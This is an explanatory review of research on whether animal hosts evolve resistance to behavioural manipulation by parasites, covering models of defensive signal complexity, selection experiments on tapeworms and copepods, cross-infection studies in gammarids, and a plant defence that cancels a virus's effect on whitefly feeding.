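In this example, complexity protects best against parasite populations of a few hundred, and less against smaller or larger ones. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2014) found a similar pattern when a population could either take a small immediate gain or cross a fitness valley to a larger one. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the small gain, even where it led to a dead end. A host might therefore be safer from full control if its parasites can easily gain partial control.

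Later in 2012, Chastain and colleagues revised their paper as *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control*. They left out the two-signal formulas and the reversal, and argued that long valleys stop even large populations because no real population can try every path. Twenty signals give about 3.5 billion combinations. The argument is fair for long valleys, but the revised proof still assumes that the adversary population is small enough.

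The reversal also assumes that parasites reproduce asexually. Many manipulative worms reproduce sexually, and mating can separate two mutations that work only together. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) found that a little mixing of genes helps a population cross a fitness valley faster. With a lot of mixing and a substantial penalty for carrying only one of the mutations, the crossing time grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never crosses.

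Del Giudice gives another reason to doubt that manipulators benefit from huge numbers. A microbe may multiply into billions inside one animal, but if it spreads only when a predator eats that animal, they all succeed or fail together. Many manipulators undergo selection this way, once per host. The N that matters for them may therefore be closer to the number of infected hosts than to the number of parasites, though 600 million infected hosts is still a large N.

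### Evidence from the immune system

The revised paper also looks for traces of defensive complexity in mammals. The genes for many cytokines, the messenger proteins that coordinate immune responses, differ little between mice and humans. Genes for antibodies, and for the proteins that display fragments of invaders to immune cells, have evolved much faster. Chastain and colleagues would expect this if complexity had slowed the arms race over control while other parts of the immune system kept evolving quickly.

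They considered whether control genes might instead stay the same because the system is so intricate that most changes break it. They rejected this explanation because a fragile system would not cope with as many pathogens as the immune system does. But a system can cope well with pathogens and still fail when a mutation alters one of its own parts, so their argument doesn't rule out that explanation. The viruses that imitate cytokines are also a problem for the theory, because they would be unlikely to keep the genes for this if it didn't benefit them.

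### Four classes of countermeasure

Del Giudice sorted the ways a nervous system might resist manipulation into four classes and considered how parasites would probably evolve in response to each. These possible defences are candidates for research, and for most of them, nobody has shown that they evolved because of parasites.

The blood-brain barrier, a layer of cells between the blood and the brain, keeps out many parasites. It also pumps dopamine and some other signalling substances out of the brain, which helps protect the brain from parasites that release these substances elsewhere in the body. Parasites can get around the barrier by entering at weak spots or by acting on glands whose hormones reach the brain. Some may also open the barrier. According to *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease*, flies infected with a fungus that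 manipulates their behaviour have a leakier barrier.

A host can make manipulation harder by making its cells less sensitive to a signalling substance, so that a parasite needs more of it to have the same effect. The host also has to produce more, but it can usually do so because it is far larger than the parasite. Parasites can respond by infecting the host in greater numbers, so that each has to produce less, or by making the host produce the substance. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats, releases an enzyme that makes infected nerve cells produce more dopamine.

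The jewel wasp is an exception. It injects venom containing dopamine, or a very similar substance, directly into a cockroach's brain, then leads the cockroach to a nest where the wasp's larva will eat it. The wasp is nearly as big as the cockroach, so it has the resources to make the dopamine. This fits well with the idea that small parasites can't easily make signals that require a lot of resources, but it doesn't show that hosts evolved such signals because of parasites. Del Giudice also notes that if the defence worked so well that parasites stopped producing the substances themselves, it would now use the host's resources without benefiting it, and selection might remove it.

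Complicating the signals is Chastain and colleagues' strategy, and Del Giudice suggests several forms of it. One is to use mixtures. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, full egg-laying behaviour requires both serotonin and a second substance, so a parasite would have to supply both. But if serotonin alone neither helped nor harmed the parasite, this would match the weaker case in the model, in which the first mutation carries no penalty.

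Hormone pulses come closer to creating a true fitness valley, where a parasite's first step towards manipulation leaves it worse off. The brain releases gonadotropin-releasing hormone, which controls the sex hormones, in bursts, and a constant level of it shuts the system down. If a parasite would benefit from raising its host's sex hormones, evolving to release this hormone steadily would lower them instead. To raise them, a population of microbes would have to release it in unison and at the right frequency.

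Individual animals could also differ slightly in their signals, so that a manipulation that works on one works poorly on the next. Birds that lay individually marked eggs use a similar principle. Microbes with short generations might adapt to one host's signals while living in it, but parasites that undergo selection only once per host cannot, because better manipulation isn't selected for until that host's fate is settled. Parasites can respond to complicated signals with complicated attacks. The jewel wasp's venom, for example, acts on several signalling systems. Parasites can also bypass the signals and change how the host's genes work.

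**Increasing robustness.** A robust system keeps working when disturbed. Spare pathways can take over from a damaged one, and feedback can bring a substance back to its normal level. But an animal also has to coordinate its behaviour, so many pathways tend to pass through a few shared substances. Del Giudice expects parasites to concentrate on these substances. The ant paper just mentioned found changes in serotonin and related substances in fungus-infected ants that resemble those in crustaceans infected with worms. This fits his expectation, but the same substances occur throughout the animal kingdom, so parasites might converge on them even if no host had ever evolved a defence.

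### Signalling networks under attack

Salathé and Soyer (2008), in *Parasites lead to evolution of robustness against gene loss*, used a simulation to study robustness more directly. They let 1,000 hosts evolve against 1,000 parasites for 2,000 generations. Each host was a small network of interacting proteins that had to give a particular response to a signal. Each parasite disabled one protein, and a host's fitness depended on how well its network still responded. Mutations could add proteins, remove them or rewire the connections.

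In 40% of the runs, the hosts never escaped the parasites. Many networks evolved to work even after losing a protein, some through redundancy, with spare proteins doing overlapping jobs, and others through an arrangement of connections that tolerated the loss. When Salathé and Soyer removed the parasites and let some of the successful hosts evolve further, redundancy tended to disappear while robust arrangements remained. An animal could therefore carry defences against parasites that no longer exist, though these would probably not be simple redundancy.

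Robustness evolved less often when parasites were more harmful, because hosts needed a variety of networks before a good one turned up, and severe parasites eliminated most new variants early. When robustness did evolve under severe attack, it was stronger. Hosts could still evolve robustness when parasites evolved up to 20 times as fast as hosts, although less easily. This result is more hopeful for the slower-evolving side than the result of the matching game.

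Applying the simulation's results to manipulation has two problems. Every simulated host met a parasite in every generation, so selection for defence was unusually strong. The parasites could also only switch a protein off, whereas a manipulator often has to send a false signal. A spare pathway can compensate for a missing signal, but it may not help the host detect a false one.

Redundancy in a real animal is also weak evidence that its ancestors faced parasites. Salathé and Soyer simulated the same networks without parasites, in an environment that disabled one protein at a time, as a changing toxin might. When the disabled protein changed every 50 generations, the networks became nearly as robust on average as those that had faced parasites, although they lost the robustness more easily afterwards.

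Later models have made the conditions more realistic. For example, *Pleiotropy promotes the evolution of inducible immune responses* (2023) models immune networks that coevolve with signal-disrupting parasites. It penalises hosts for larger networks and varies their lifetime risk of infection from 10% to 90%.

### What the defences cost

Complicated signals need more receptors, more enzymes and more energy. Most of these features are permanent. In the earlier example, where 5% of hosts were infected, protection alone could not make a permanent defence spread if the defence reduced lifetime reproduction by more than 1%.

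Small animals are the least able to support a complex nervous system. Very small nerve cells fire at random more often and cannot hold enough mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, to keep firing quickly. Thin nerve fibres carry signals slowly and less accurately, and correcting the errors takes more cells or more energy. Insects therefore use shortcuts, such as a few command neurons that control whole patterns of behaviour. Del Giudice thinks these limits partly explain why the most striking manipulations involve ants, snails and small crustaceans.

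Ants may also be poorly defended because a colony loses little when one worker dies. Selection for a defence that uses many resources but saves only individual workers should therefore be weak. Comparing related social and solitary insects could help separate this explanation from the one about brain size.

Engineers and biologists also describe a robustness-fragility trade-off, in which making a system withstand one disturbance tends to make it vulnerable to another. An extra receptor is one more part that a mutation can damage. Stronger feedback keeps a substance's level steady during slow changes but can make it swing wildly after fast ones, and it makes the animal less flexible. A defence that lowers a host's normal serotonin to offset a common parasite leaves the host badly adjusted when the parasite is absent, which is an example of evolved dependence.

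Many neural features probably have enough other benefits to be worth having even without parasites. Mixtures of substances let a nerve cell control the timing of its effects more finely. Pulses resist noise and may save energy, and redundancy protects against injury as well as parasites. Protection from manipulation might then be a side effect. But the more useful a feature is for other purposes, the less reason there is to think that parasites shaped it.

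The number of signals alone doesn't show how well protected an animal is. More than 30 substances regulate one part of a crustacean's stomach, which only pumps and filters food. Yet in some crustaceans, changing a single substance can alter a whole set of behaviours.

### Serotonin in gammarids, dopamine in rats

Perrot-Minnot and colleagues (2014), in *Multidimensionality in host manipulation mimicked by serotonin injection*, studied gammarids, small freshwater crustaceans that spiny-headed worms manipulate. They measured six traits, including activity, attraction to light and use of refuges, in infected animals and in uninfected ones injected with serotonin. Traits that infection changed strongly also tended to change strongly after the injection. They concluded that the whole set of changes can come at least partly from disturbing one major mechanism.

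Law's *Serotonin Involved in a Slug Host's Response to a Parasite* describes a similar case. In an experiment, slugs given Prozac, which raises serotonin, stopped avoiding parasitic roundworms, as infected slugs do.

Rats are different. Those infected with *Toxoplasma* lose their aversion to the smell of cats and may even approach it. The parasite raises dopamine, but raising dopamine in uninfected rodents did not attract them to cats and, if anything, seemed to make them avoid cats more. Del Giudice takes this as a sign that the larger brain uses a more complex code, or that its feedback counteracts sudden changes.

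The comparison varies both the animal and the substance. *Experimental manipulation of monoamine levels alters personality in crickets* (2018) suggests that the substance may matter more. Raising serotonin made crickets less active and less aggressive, but a drug that imitates dopamine had no significant effect on their behaviour at any dose tested. Both results come from crickets, which have small brains, so brain size cannot explain the difference. However, the dopamine-like drug was a human medicine that may work poorly in insects, so the result weakens Del Giudice's interpretation but does not refute it. A better test would alter the same substance in large-brained and small-brained hosts that both have parasites acting on it.

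*Toxoplasma* changes the rat's behaviour, whatever its method. If rats have a complex code, it has forced the parasite to use a more elaborate attack but hasn't prevented the manipulation. Fish brains are vulnerable too. California killifish with flukes in their brains swim jerkily near the surface, where birds catch them, and *Brain-encysting trematodes (Euhaplorchis californiensis) decrease raphe serotonergic activity in California killifish* links the infection to lower activity in a serotonin system.

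### Why complex manipulation is unknown in humans

Del Giudice found no established case of a parasite that manipulates human behaviour as an adaptation, apart from simple symptoms such as coughing and scratching. One explanation is that a large, well-protected brain is too complicated for parasites to control. On this view, the brain can "outcompute" a parasite whose size limits its abilities.

But parasites also have little to gain from manipulating people, because few animals eat us today and a parasite that needs its host to be eaten would mostly fail. Predators killed many of our ancestors, and a study that found *Toxoplasma*-infected chimpanzees attracted to leopard urine suggests that such manipulation may once have worked on apes. The study's sample was very small, and Del Giudice treats the result as an anecdote until someone repeats it. Studies of *Toxoplasma* in people have reported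 scattered differences, such as more self-harm among infected women, but one large study found no effect on personality. Any real effects could be by-products of what the parasite does in rodents.

Rabies is the main evidence against the idea that large brains are secure from hijacking. People with the "furious" form of the disease become agitated, salivate heavily and cannot bear water. Infected animals behave in much the same way, which helps the virus spread through bites. Humans almost never pass rabies to one another, so the human symptoms are probably a by-product. Even so, the virus, which has no nervous system, produces a coordinated pattern of symptoms in the largest brain of any primate.

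Rabies also exposes a gap in the theory. The virus never had to adapt to the human brain, because what it evolved to do in other mammals works on people too. Related species share much of their signalling, so its complexity protects a host only until a parasite evolves to manipulate one of the host's relatives.

### Criticism and possible tests

A psychiatrist's blog post, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working*, objects to Del Giudice's theory because some systems that parasites would benefit from controlling appear easy to control. Amphetamines raise dopamine reliably, antipsychotic drugs reduce its effects, and corticosteroids suppress the immune system. The post argues that these systems should be better defended if parasites had been attacking them for hundreds of millions of years.

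Drugs are an imperfect stand-in for parasites. Because factories make them, we can learn little from their success about defences that work by making a parasite use more of its own resources to manipulate its host. Changing the level of dopamine is also easier than making an animal do the one thing that a parasite needs. Drugs are a stronger objection to the idea that feedback evolved to detect tampering, because such a detector should catch a large and lasting change in dopamine.

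The other objection concerns drugs that stop working. About 10 to 20% of patients on antidepressants suddenly lose the benefit, and Del Giudice suggests that the brain may be treating the drug as a parasite's attack. Slate Star Codex replies that living things keep their internal conditions stable, so they would try to lower raised serotonin even if parasites had never manipulated their ancestors. This is the simpler explanation. To favour Del Giudice's, researchers would need to find a response that ordinary regulation doesn't predict, such as one that starts only when there are also signs of infection.

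Del Giudice also proposes disabling a suspected defence to see whether a parasite then controls the animal more easily, or comparing related populations that have lived with and without the same manipulator. Features as old and widespread as pulsed hormones hardly vary between species, so researchers will need to model them mathematically first. To study defences that can evolve faster, biologists can breed hosts with short generations alongside a parasite or without it, or select directly for animals that resist its control.

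## Infection experiments on whether hosts evolve resistance

In 2019, Hafer‐Hahmann published two selection experiments on the tapeworm *S. solidus* and its copepod host. In one, she bred from worms that manipulated their copepods strongly or weakly, and the worms changed quickly. In the other, she bred from copepods that responded strongly or weakly to the worm. The copepods also changed, but most of the change was not resistance.

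### Breeding worms, then breeding copepods

For the first experiment, Hafer-Hahmann took the tapeworm through its whole life cycle in the laboratory. *Evolutionary nightmare* (Schnydrig, 2019) describes how she filmed infected copepods after a disturbance in the water and sorted them into very active and less active animals. She then let the worms inside them mature and gave the worms' offspring to new copepods. The two groups of copepods differed more with each generation. She had not selectively bred the copepods, so the worms must have inherited the difference. The experiment ran for three generations and, according to *Data from: Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation* (2019), revealed no obvious drawback to the change.

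The second experiment used copepods and worms from the same brackish lagoon in northern Germany. Hafer-Hahmann exposed each of 463 male copepods to one larva, and 159 became infected. She filmed each animal after the simulated predator strike described earlier, on three days when the worm was too young to infect a fish and on three days when it was old enough. Each copepod's score was its average activity in the later period minus its average in the earlier one. A copepod that moved 10% of the time at first and 40% later scored 0.30. She used the difference so that she would not simply be selecting lively or sluggish animals.

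A random quarter of the infected males fathered a control line. Of the rest, the third with the highest scores fathered a "susceptible" line and the third with the lowest scores a "resistant" one. Each line had three replicates, each infected with a different family of worms, and there were three rounds of selection. The worms always came from stored eggs of the same families, so they couldn't evolve in response to changes in the hosts.

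The lines diverged, with susceptible copepods scoring higher than resistant ones (p = 0.019). The controls scored in between and did not differ clearly from either.

Susceptible copepods moved more than resistant ones both while the worm was young and once it was infective, and there was no sign overall that this difference depended on infection (p > 0.9). If the resistant line had evolved resistance to manipulation, the two lines should have differed only when infected, with resistant copepods moving more than susceptible ones while the worm was young and less once it was infective.

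A general difference in activity could affect the score even though the score was designed to exclude it. Hafer-Hahmann's explanation is that young worms suppressed activity efficiently whatever the copepod's normal level, whereas older worms were less effective at raising it. The table uses invented numbers for two copepod lines that the worm controls equally well.

| Line | Uninfected | With a young worm | With an infective worm | Score |
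|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 60% | 15% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Sluggish | 40% | 15% | 40% | 0.25 |

The sluggish line gets the lower score and would pass for resistant, although the worm has the same hold on it.

A shift like this could still help a copepod in nature, since an animal that starts out calmer ends up less conspicuous when the worm makes it more active. Read and Braithwaite had suggested this kind of recalibration, and it is a possible route to evolved dependence.

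In the first generation after selection began, uninfected copepods of the susceptible line were clearly more active than those of the resistant line. By the third and last generation, that difference had vanished, but infected copepods of the two lines still differed once their worms were infective, as would be expected if the hosts' response to the worm had changed. By then, however, only the susceptible line differed from the controls, so if the copepods had evolved anything specific to the worm, it was probably greater susceptibility. Hafer-Hahmann thinks resistance might evolve given more time. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on 32 to 34 uninfected animals per line, and the test of whether the effect of infection changed over the generations was not significant (p = 0.068).

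She also checked whether selection had changed the copepods' resistance to infection. Worms infected the three lines about equally often and developed and grew about equally well in all of them. The copepods' response also did not depend on which worm family they received.

### What three generations could have revealed

A standard formula from animal breeding gives a rough idea of how much change to expect:

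R = h² × S.

S is the difference between the chosen parents and the average of their generation, h² is the heritability (the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes), and R is the resulting change in the offspring. Hafer-Hahmann could select only fathers, because adult females are too large and opaque to check reliably for worms. Mothers contribute half the offspring's genes, so selecting only fathers halves S.

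Over the three rounds, the fathers chosen for the susceptible and resistant lines differed by a total of about 1.42 on the activity score. Fathers contribute only half of their offspring's genes, so the effective difference was 0.71. With a heritability of 0.3, the lines should have ended up about 0.21 apart, and with a heritability of 0.05, only about 0.04. Individual scores varied by about 0.18 around their average, and the last generation had 70 to 80 infected copepods per line. With that sample, a gap of 0.21 would have been obvious, but one of 0.04 could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large stock of existing resistance genes in these copepods, but it provides little evidence about slow evolution from rare or weak variants.

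Chance is harder to rule out than the p-values suggest. At most ten males and fifteen females founded each generation of a line in each replicate, and in groups that small a trait's average can drift without selection. The analysis included 1,517 copepods, but selection acted on nine small populations, three for each line. The statistical model accounted for differences between replicates but not for each line drifting separately within a replicate.

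The choice of animals also matters, because the founders came from a laboratory culture that may have lost rare variants still present in the lagoon. But the wild population may have had few resistance variants to begin with. Surveys usually find *S. solidus* in few wild copepods, and by the rare-enemy reasoning above, selection for resistance would then have been weak.

For the same reasons, the difference between how quickly the worms and the copepods responded to selection is probably somewhat exaggerated. The tapeworm is a hermaphrodite, so a breeder can select both partners in a pair, which by itself doubles the expected response. The difference still fits the expectation that parasites usually adapt faster than hosts, but measuring it fairly would require a host experiment with selection on both sexes.

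### Hosts with and without a history

Another approach is to compare populations that have already evolved under natural selection. In a cross-infection experiment, biologists collect hosts and parasites from several places and infect the hosts with different parasites in many combinations. If hosts from one place resist every strain better than other hosts do, they have general resistance. If a parasite does better or worse in its local hosts than in foreign ones, one side has become locally adapted to the other.

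In *Variation between populations and local adaptation in acanthocephalan-induced parasite manipulation*, Franceschi, Cornet and colleagues (2010) infected gammarids with local and foreign spiny-headed worms, using six populations of the parasite and its host. Local worms tended to infect their hosts more successfully than foreign ones, though the difference was clear in only two populations. Worms from some places manipulated their hosts more strongly than worms from others, but whether the host was local made no difference. However, the worms had less effect on gammarids from every naturally infected population than on gammarids from a population that had never lived with the parasite.

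This may be the best evidence that hosts have evolved resistance to manipulation in the wild. The lack of local adaptation is compatible with this, because a trait that blunts the effect of every strain would leave no local pattern. But it fits poorly with the matching game described earlier, in which hosts escape only the strains that attack their own version of a pathway.

Franceschi and colleagues tested only one population without a history of infection, which weakens their evidence. Those gammarids could have been unusually sensitive for an unrelated reason, such as the predators in their stream or chance differences in their ancestry. Testing several uninfected populations would help address this problem, but adding more infected ones would not.

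Before her selection experiments, Hafer-Hahmann, then publishing as Hafer, had looked for similar differences among copepods. In *Differences between populations in host manipulation by the tapeworm Schistocephalus solidus* (Hafer 2017), she infected copepods from Germany and Norway with tapeworms from each country, in all four combinations, and followed 127 infected and 63 uninfected copepods for 16 days. Once the worms were infective, differences in the infected copepods' behaviour depended almost entirely on the worms' origin. German worms made both kinds of copepod more active than Norwegian worms did. The copepods' origin mattered only earlier, around days 6 to 8, when infected Norwegian copepods slowed down more than infected German ones. Uninfected copepods from the two places behaved alike at that age, so a difference in baseline activity can't explain this.

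German copepods may therefore resist the early manipulation a little better. But it's unclear how this would help them, since the worm keeps its host away from predators in that phase. The difference might have arisen by chance during the years the two populations spent in laboratory tanks.

Hafer found no local adaptation. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized effect, but it had a slightly less than 50% chance of detecting a small one. It also included only two populations on each side, so it could have missed a pattern that more populations would reveal.

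Her results also conflict somewhat with the later selection experiment, where the lasting difference between lines was in the late phase, which the copepods' origin hadn't affected. Hafer‐Hahmann suggests that resistance to the early phase may vary between populations but hardly at all within one, which would leave too little variation for selection to act on.

The results for gammarids and copepods roughly match the models of costs and prevalence. The gammarids, whose worm was common enough to exert selection on them, show signs of resistance, while the copepods, whose worm appears to be rare, show hardly any. This is weak evidence for the models, because the two cases also differ in their parasites, their nervous systems and much else.

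A population can also look resistant because its parasites gain little from manipulating their hosts. Fayard and colleagues tested this in four populations of a related spiny-headed worm, using the amount of fish in the water as a measure of how easily the worm reaches its next host. In *Inter-population variation in the intensity of host manipulation by the fish acanthocephalan*, they report the strongest manipulation in two of the populations with the fewest fish, where a worm that waits passively is least likely to be eaten. Those populations also had the highest prevalence of infection. If hosts were driving the differences, we would expect the most heavily infected populations to have evolved the most resistance and show the weakest manipulation. The results from these four populations only partly support the predator explanation, but they are a good reason to distrust any survey that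 compares places without also infecting hosts with worms from the other places.

Whole groups of hosts might also differ in how well they resist. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2026) combined 207 studies of parasitic worms in 80 kinds of host. The hosts' ancestry accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how strongly the worms affected behaviour, so no large group of animals stands out as well defended, at least among the hosts studied so far. But the comparison can't distinguish resistant hosts from weakly manipulative worms, because different hosts mostly have different worms.

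A shared history with the parasite seems to matter for some definitive hosts as well. In *Winning the arms race*, Sheath, Dick and colleagues (2018) offered infected or uninfected gammarids to four species of fish. The chub and barbel came from breeding stock whose native river contains the parasite, while the goldfish and carp came from stock with no known contact with it. None of the fish had encountered the parasite before, so they could not have learned to avoid it. Chub attacked infected prey at about a quarter of the rate for uninfected prey, and barbel at somewhat over a third, although the difference in barbel could be due to chance. Both also took longer to handle each infected gammarid. Goldfish and carp attacked both kinds of prey at similar rates and ended up with 8 to 27 worms each, compared with one to five in the chub and one in the barbel.

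In Lafferty's model, a definitive host should refuse infected prey only if the parasite harms the host a lot. Some of the goldfish had perforated intestines, so the harm can be serious. But chub and barbel live in rivers and the other two species live in still water. Sheath and colleagues argue that the difference in habitat shouldn't matter because all four species eat gammarids in nature, but with only two species from each habitat, it's difficult to be sure.

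### Inherited differences in a wasp

Unlike these experiments, a 2012 study by Martinez, Fleury and Varaldi, which Hafer‐Hahmann cites, directly measured whether relatives resist manipulation to a similar degree. The host was a small wasp, *Leptopilina boulardi*, that lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae.

Only one wasp can emerge from each fly larva, so an uninfected female usually rejects a larva that already contains an egg. A female carrying a certain virus readily adds another, which mostly wastes her eggs. *Competitive outcome of multiple infections in a behavior‐manipulating virus/wasp interaction* explains that the virus benefits because it can spread between young wasps that share a fly larva, as well as from mother to offspring.

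Martinez and colleagues established 30 lines of wasps from five populations and infected them all with the same strain of virus. The virus changed egg-laying less in some lines than in others, and these differences persisted across generations. The amount of virus in the wasps did not explain the differences. This measurement matters most here because it separates resistance to manipulation from resistance to infection. However, they measured the amount of virus in only four of the more extreme lines, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

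The wasp results may have a baseline problem similar to the copepods'. Two of the extreme lines also differed in how many eggs their females carried. A wasp with more eggs might lay them more freely whether or not it has the virus, so part of the apparent susceptibility could reflect a difference in egg supply.

The populations came from places where the virus was common and places where it was rare. If the virus had been selecting for resistance, wasps from heavily infected places should have resisted better, but they didn't. However, there were only five populations, and migration between them could hide a difference. The virus may also do less net harm than the wasted eggs suggest. According to *Chromosome-level genome assemblies of two parasitoid biocontrol wasps reveal the parthenogenesis mechanism*, infected wasp eggs are better at escaping the fly's immune defences, but infected wasps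 develop more slowly and lose out to a related species. The wasps have the inherited variation that selection would need, but there's no sign yet that the virus has selected for resistance.

### A plant that cancels the effect on an insect

Sometimes an organism other than the manipulated host resists the manipulation. Tomato yellow leaf curl virus lives in tomato plants and in the whiteflies that carry it between them. Whiteflies with the virus feed more, which helps it spread. Liu, Preisser and colleagues (2017), in *Plant defence negates pathogen manipulation of vector behaviour*, tested whether the plant could undo this change in feeding.

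Researchers used tomato plants with low, normal and high levels of jasmonic acid, a hormone that controls defences against plant-eating insects. They attached a thin gold wire to each whitefly and recorded its feeding electrically for six hours, using 25 virus carriers and 25 virus-free insects on each type of plant. Carriers generally spent over three times as long as virus-free insects releasing saliva into the plant's sap vessels, the step that transmits the virus. This difference disappeared on plants with high levels of the hormone. Virus-free whiteflies drank about equally from all three types of plant, so the hormone wasn't simply deterring all whiteflies from feeding.

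Liu and colleagues then put five virus-carrying whiteflies on each of a new set of plants for two days. Ten days later, plants with high levels of the hormone contained 74% less virus than those with low levels. With only 14 plants, that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.077), but ordinary plants sprayed with the hormone similarly contained 88% less virus than unsprayed ones. When the researchers injected the virus directly, plants with high and low levels became equally infected. The hormone therefore seems to have worked by changing the whiteflies' behaviour and not by attacking the virus, although a test with 15 injected plants could have missed a modest direct effect.

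This is the most complete demonstration that a defence can cancel a manipulation and reduce the parasite's spread. It doesn't show that hosts evolve resistance to manipulation, because the plants with low and high jasmonic acid were a mutant and an engineered line. Jasmonic acid also defends many plants against insects that carry no virus. The plant removed the conditions under which the manipulation works, without making the whitefly any better at resisting the virus.

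The virus can also suppress the plant's defences against whiteflies. *Plant begomoviruses subvert ubiquitination to suppress plant defenses against insect vectors* describes how it weakens the jasmonic acid pathway in infected tobacco, so that whiteflies survive better and lay more eggs. Whiteflies carrying the virus did worse than virus-free ones when moved to cotton, which the virus can't infect, so the benefit comes from the weakened plant. *Jasmonic acid-related resistance in tomato mediates interactions between whitefly and whitefly-transmitted virus* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2017) found that whiteflies on highly resistant tomatoes also did better if the plant was infected.

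A second tomato virus appears to attack plant defences with similar effect. *Neophytadiene, a Plant Specialized Metabolite, Mediates the Virus‐Vector‐Plant Tripartite Interactions*, a 2025 study, found that whiteflies on infected plants spent nearly three times as long releasing saliva into the sap vessels as those on healthy plants. A defence that works well in an uninfected plant may therefore work much less well after infection.

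### Scarce resistance or scarce testing

The only evidence that hosts evolve resistance to manipulation is one comparison of gammarids, inherited variation in one wasp species and an ambiguous response in one copepod species. There may be so little evidence because hosts rarely evolve resistance, or because biologists have rarely looked for it.

Researchers have rarely tested whether hosts evolve resistance to manipulation. Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites: A Look Back Before Moving Forward*, found that over the previous decade reviews and theoretical papers had multiplied faster than experiments, and the use of experimental infections had declined. A more recent review, *Hooking the scientific community on thorny-headed worms*, calls knowledge of manipulation by spiny-headed worms fragmentary, although these are among the best-studied manipulators. Nobody seems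 to have repeated the selection experiment on copepods with more generations or with selection on both sexes.

The studies that do exist are also likely to overlook resistance. A host that resists manipulation completely behaves normally when infected, so a biologist may conclude that the parasite doesn't manipulate and publish nothing. Hafer‐Hahmann's 2026 meta-analysis found strong signs of this publication bias. Less precise studies, which are usually small, reported larger effects in the expected direction, as happens when null results go unpublished. She also suspects that biologists prefer to study hosts whose behaviour changes dramatically, which are the hosts least likely to be resistant.

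Relying on wild-caught hosts could also hide resistance. In the same meta-analysis, infective worms changed behaviour by about 0.85 standard deviations in naturally infected hosts but by about 0.47 in hosts that researchers had infected. The evidence for a real difference was statistically weak, and the two sets of studies covered different species. If the difference is real, one reason might be that bold animals pick up more worms, as may have happened with the Baltic sticklebacks. Field studies would then underestimate how well hosts resist manipulation.

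However, there are good reasons to expect resistance to manipulation to be uncommon, even where biologists look for it properly. Spiny-headed worms tend to sterilise their intermediate hosts, and selection then no longer favours resisting the manipulation. The tapeworm that hardly changed the copepods infects sticklebacks next. Biologists founded nine lake populations of sticklebacks and followed them for seven years. In lakes with many infections, the fish went on to show more severe fibrosis, an inherited tendency to form scar tissue around the worm, and infections fell. Defences against infection can apparently strengthen within a few years. Selection may favour them before resistance to manipulation because they spare the host both the loss of energy to the worm and the harm from manipulation.

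In the 2024 study *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*, Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset used a laser to kill spiny-headed worms inside living gammarids. The hosts' changes were only partly reversible. An immune system that destroys a mature worm might therefore leave its host partly manipulated, which makes early defences more valuable than they would be if behaviour returned to normal at once.

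Scarce testing seems to be the main explanation for now, because one short selection experiment on a host that rarely meets its parasite can't establish that hosts in general fail to evolve resistance. Gammarids from heavily infected streams would be better subjects, if breeders can raise enough generations. The breeders would need to select both sexes, keep many separate lines and measure uninfected animals from every line in every generation, so that a change in temperament is not mistaken for resistance again.

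## Tolerance, avoidance and group defence as observed in animals

A host that can't stop a parasite from changing its behaviour may still preserve some of its ability to reproduce. In *Making the best of a bad situation*, Daoust, King and colleagues (2015) proposed two ways a host might do this. Partial resistance would postpone the host's death long enough for it to breed again, while bypass would only soften the effect of the manipulation. They presented both as little-explored possibilities, not documented defences.

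Partial resistance makes most sense against a parasite that changes several traits at once. Suppose a worm leaves its host fertile but draws it towards light and keeps it out of refuges, raising its daily risk of death to 10%. If the host needs 12 days to finish a brood, it has a 28% chance of surviving that long. If it kept using refuges, halving the risk, its chance would be 54%. The worm would probably still reach a predator, but later, so selection on the worm to overcome the defence might be fairly weak.

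Early breeding comes closest to a documented way for hosts to bypass manipulation. *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation* (Jensen, Weidner and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the known responses to parasites that threaten later reproduction. One study it cites describes a shift in the life history of an African fish after a castrating parasite invaded. But early breeding would help against castration even if the parasite never affected the fish's behaviour. People also catch this fish, and fishing can favour early breeding. Cases like this show that hosts can reproduce before a parasite stops them, but not that manipulation caused the change.

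Some hosts survive the manipulation. Hafer (2016) notes in *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* that an insect guarding a parasite's young may eventually recover, though with severely reduced fitness. Selection could then favour hosts that recover better.

Hafer also describes cases in which a second parasite seems to block the first. One spiny-headed worm makes gammarids swim higher in the water, where birds can catch them. A microscopic parasite that passes from mother to offspring would die if a bird ate its host. Wild gammarids carrying both stayed at about the same depth as those carrying only the microscopic parasite. Biologists saw a similar pattern in gammarids that carried flukes and roundworms, but when they removed the roundworms and later put them back, the gammarids' behaviour didn't change as expected. The evidence from gammarids with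 the spiny-headed worm also comes from natural infections, so it needs the same test.

### Compensating in advance

If nearly every member of a population carries the same parasite, the population may evolve to offset its effects before infection. Suppose an animal does best with a serotonin level of 100, and infection raises the level by 30. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from 100, the best inherited baseline is

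baseline = 100 − 30 × P,

where P is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 80%, the baseline is 76. Infected animals then have a level of 106, close to the best, while uninfected ones stay at 76 and do worse. At a prevalence of 5%, the baseline is 98.5, which is hardly a change at all. Pre-emptive compensation should therefore evolve only against common parasites.

This is one route to evolved dependence, which Fellous and Salvaudon's *How can your parasites become your allies?* describes as a host's loss of the ability to live without parasites that have often infected it. Its clearest example is the wasp *Asobara tabida*, which carries the bacterium *Wolbachia*. Wasps cured of the bacterium with antibiotics cannot produce eggs. To protect itself, the bacterium interferes with the wasp's control of cell death, and without that interference the eggs fail to develop. The wasp therefore depends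 on a bacterium that may never have benefited it.

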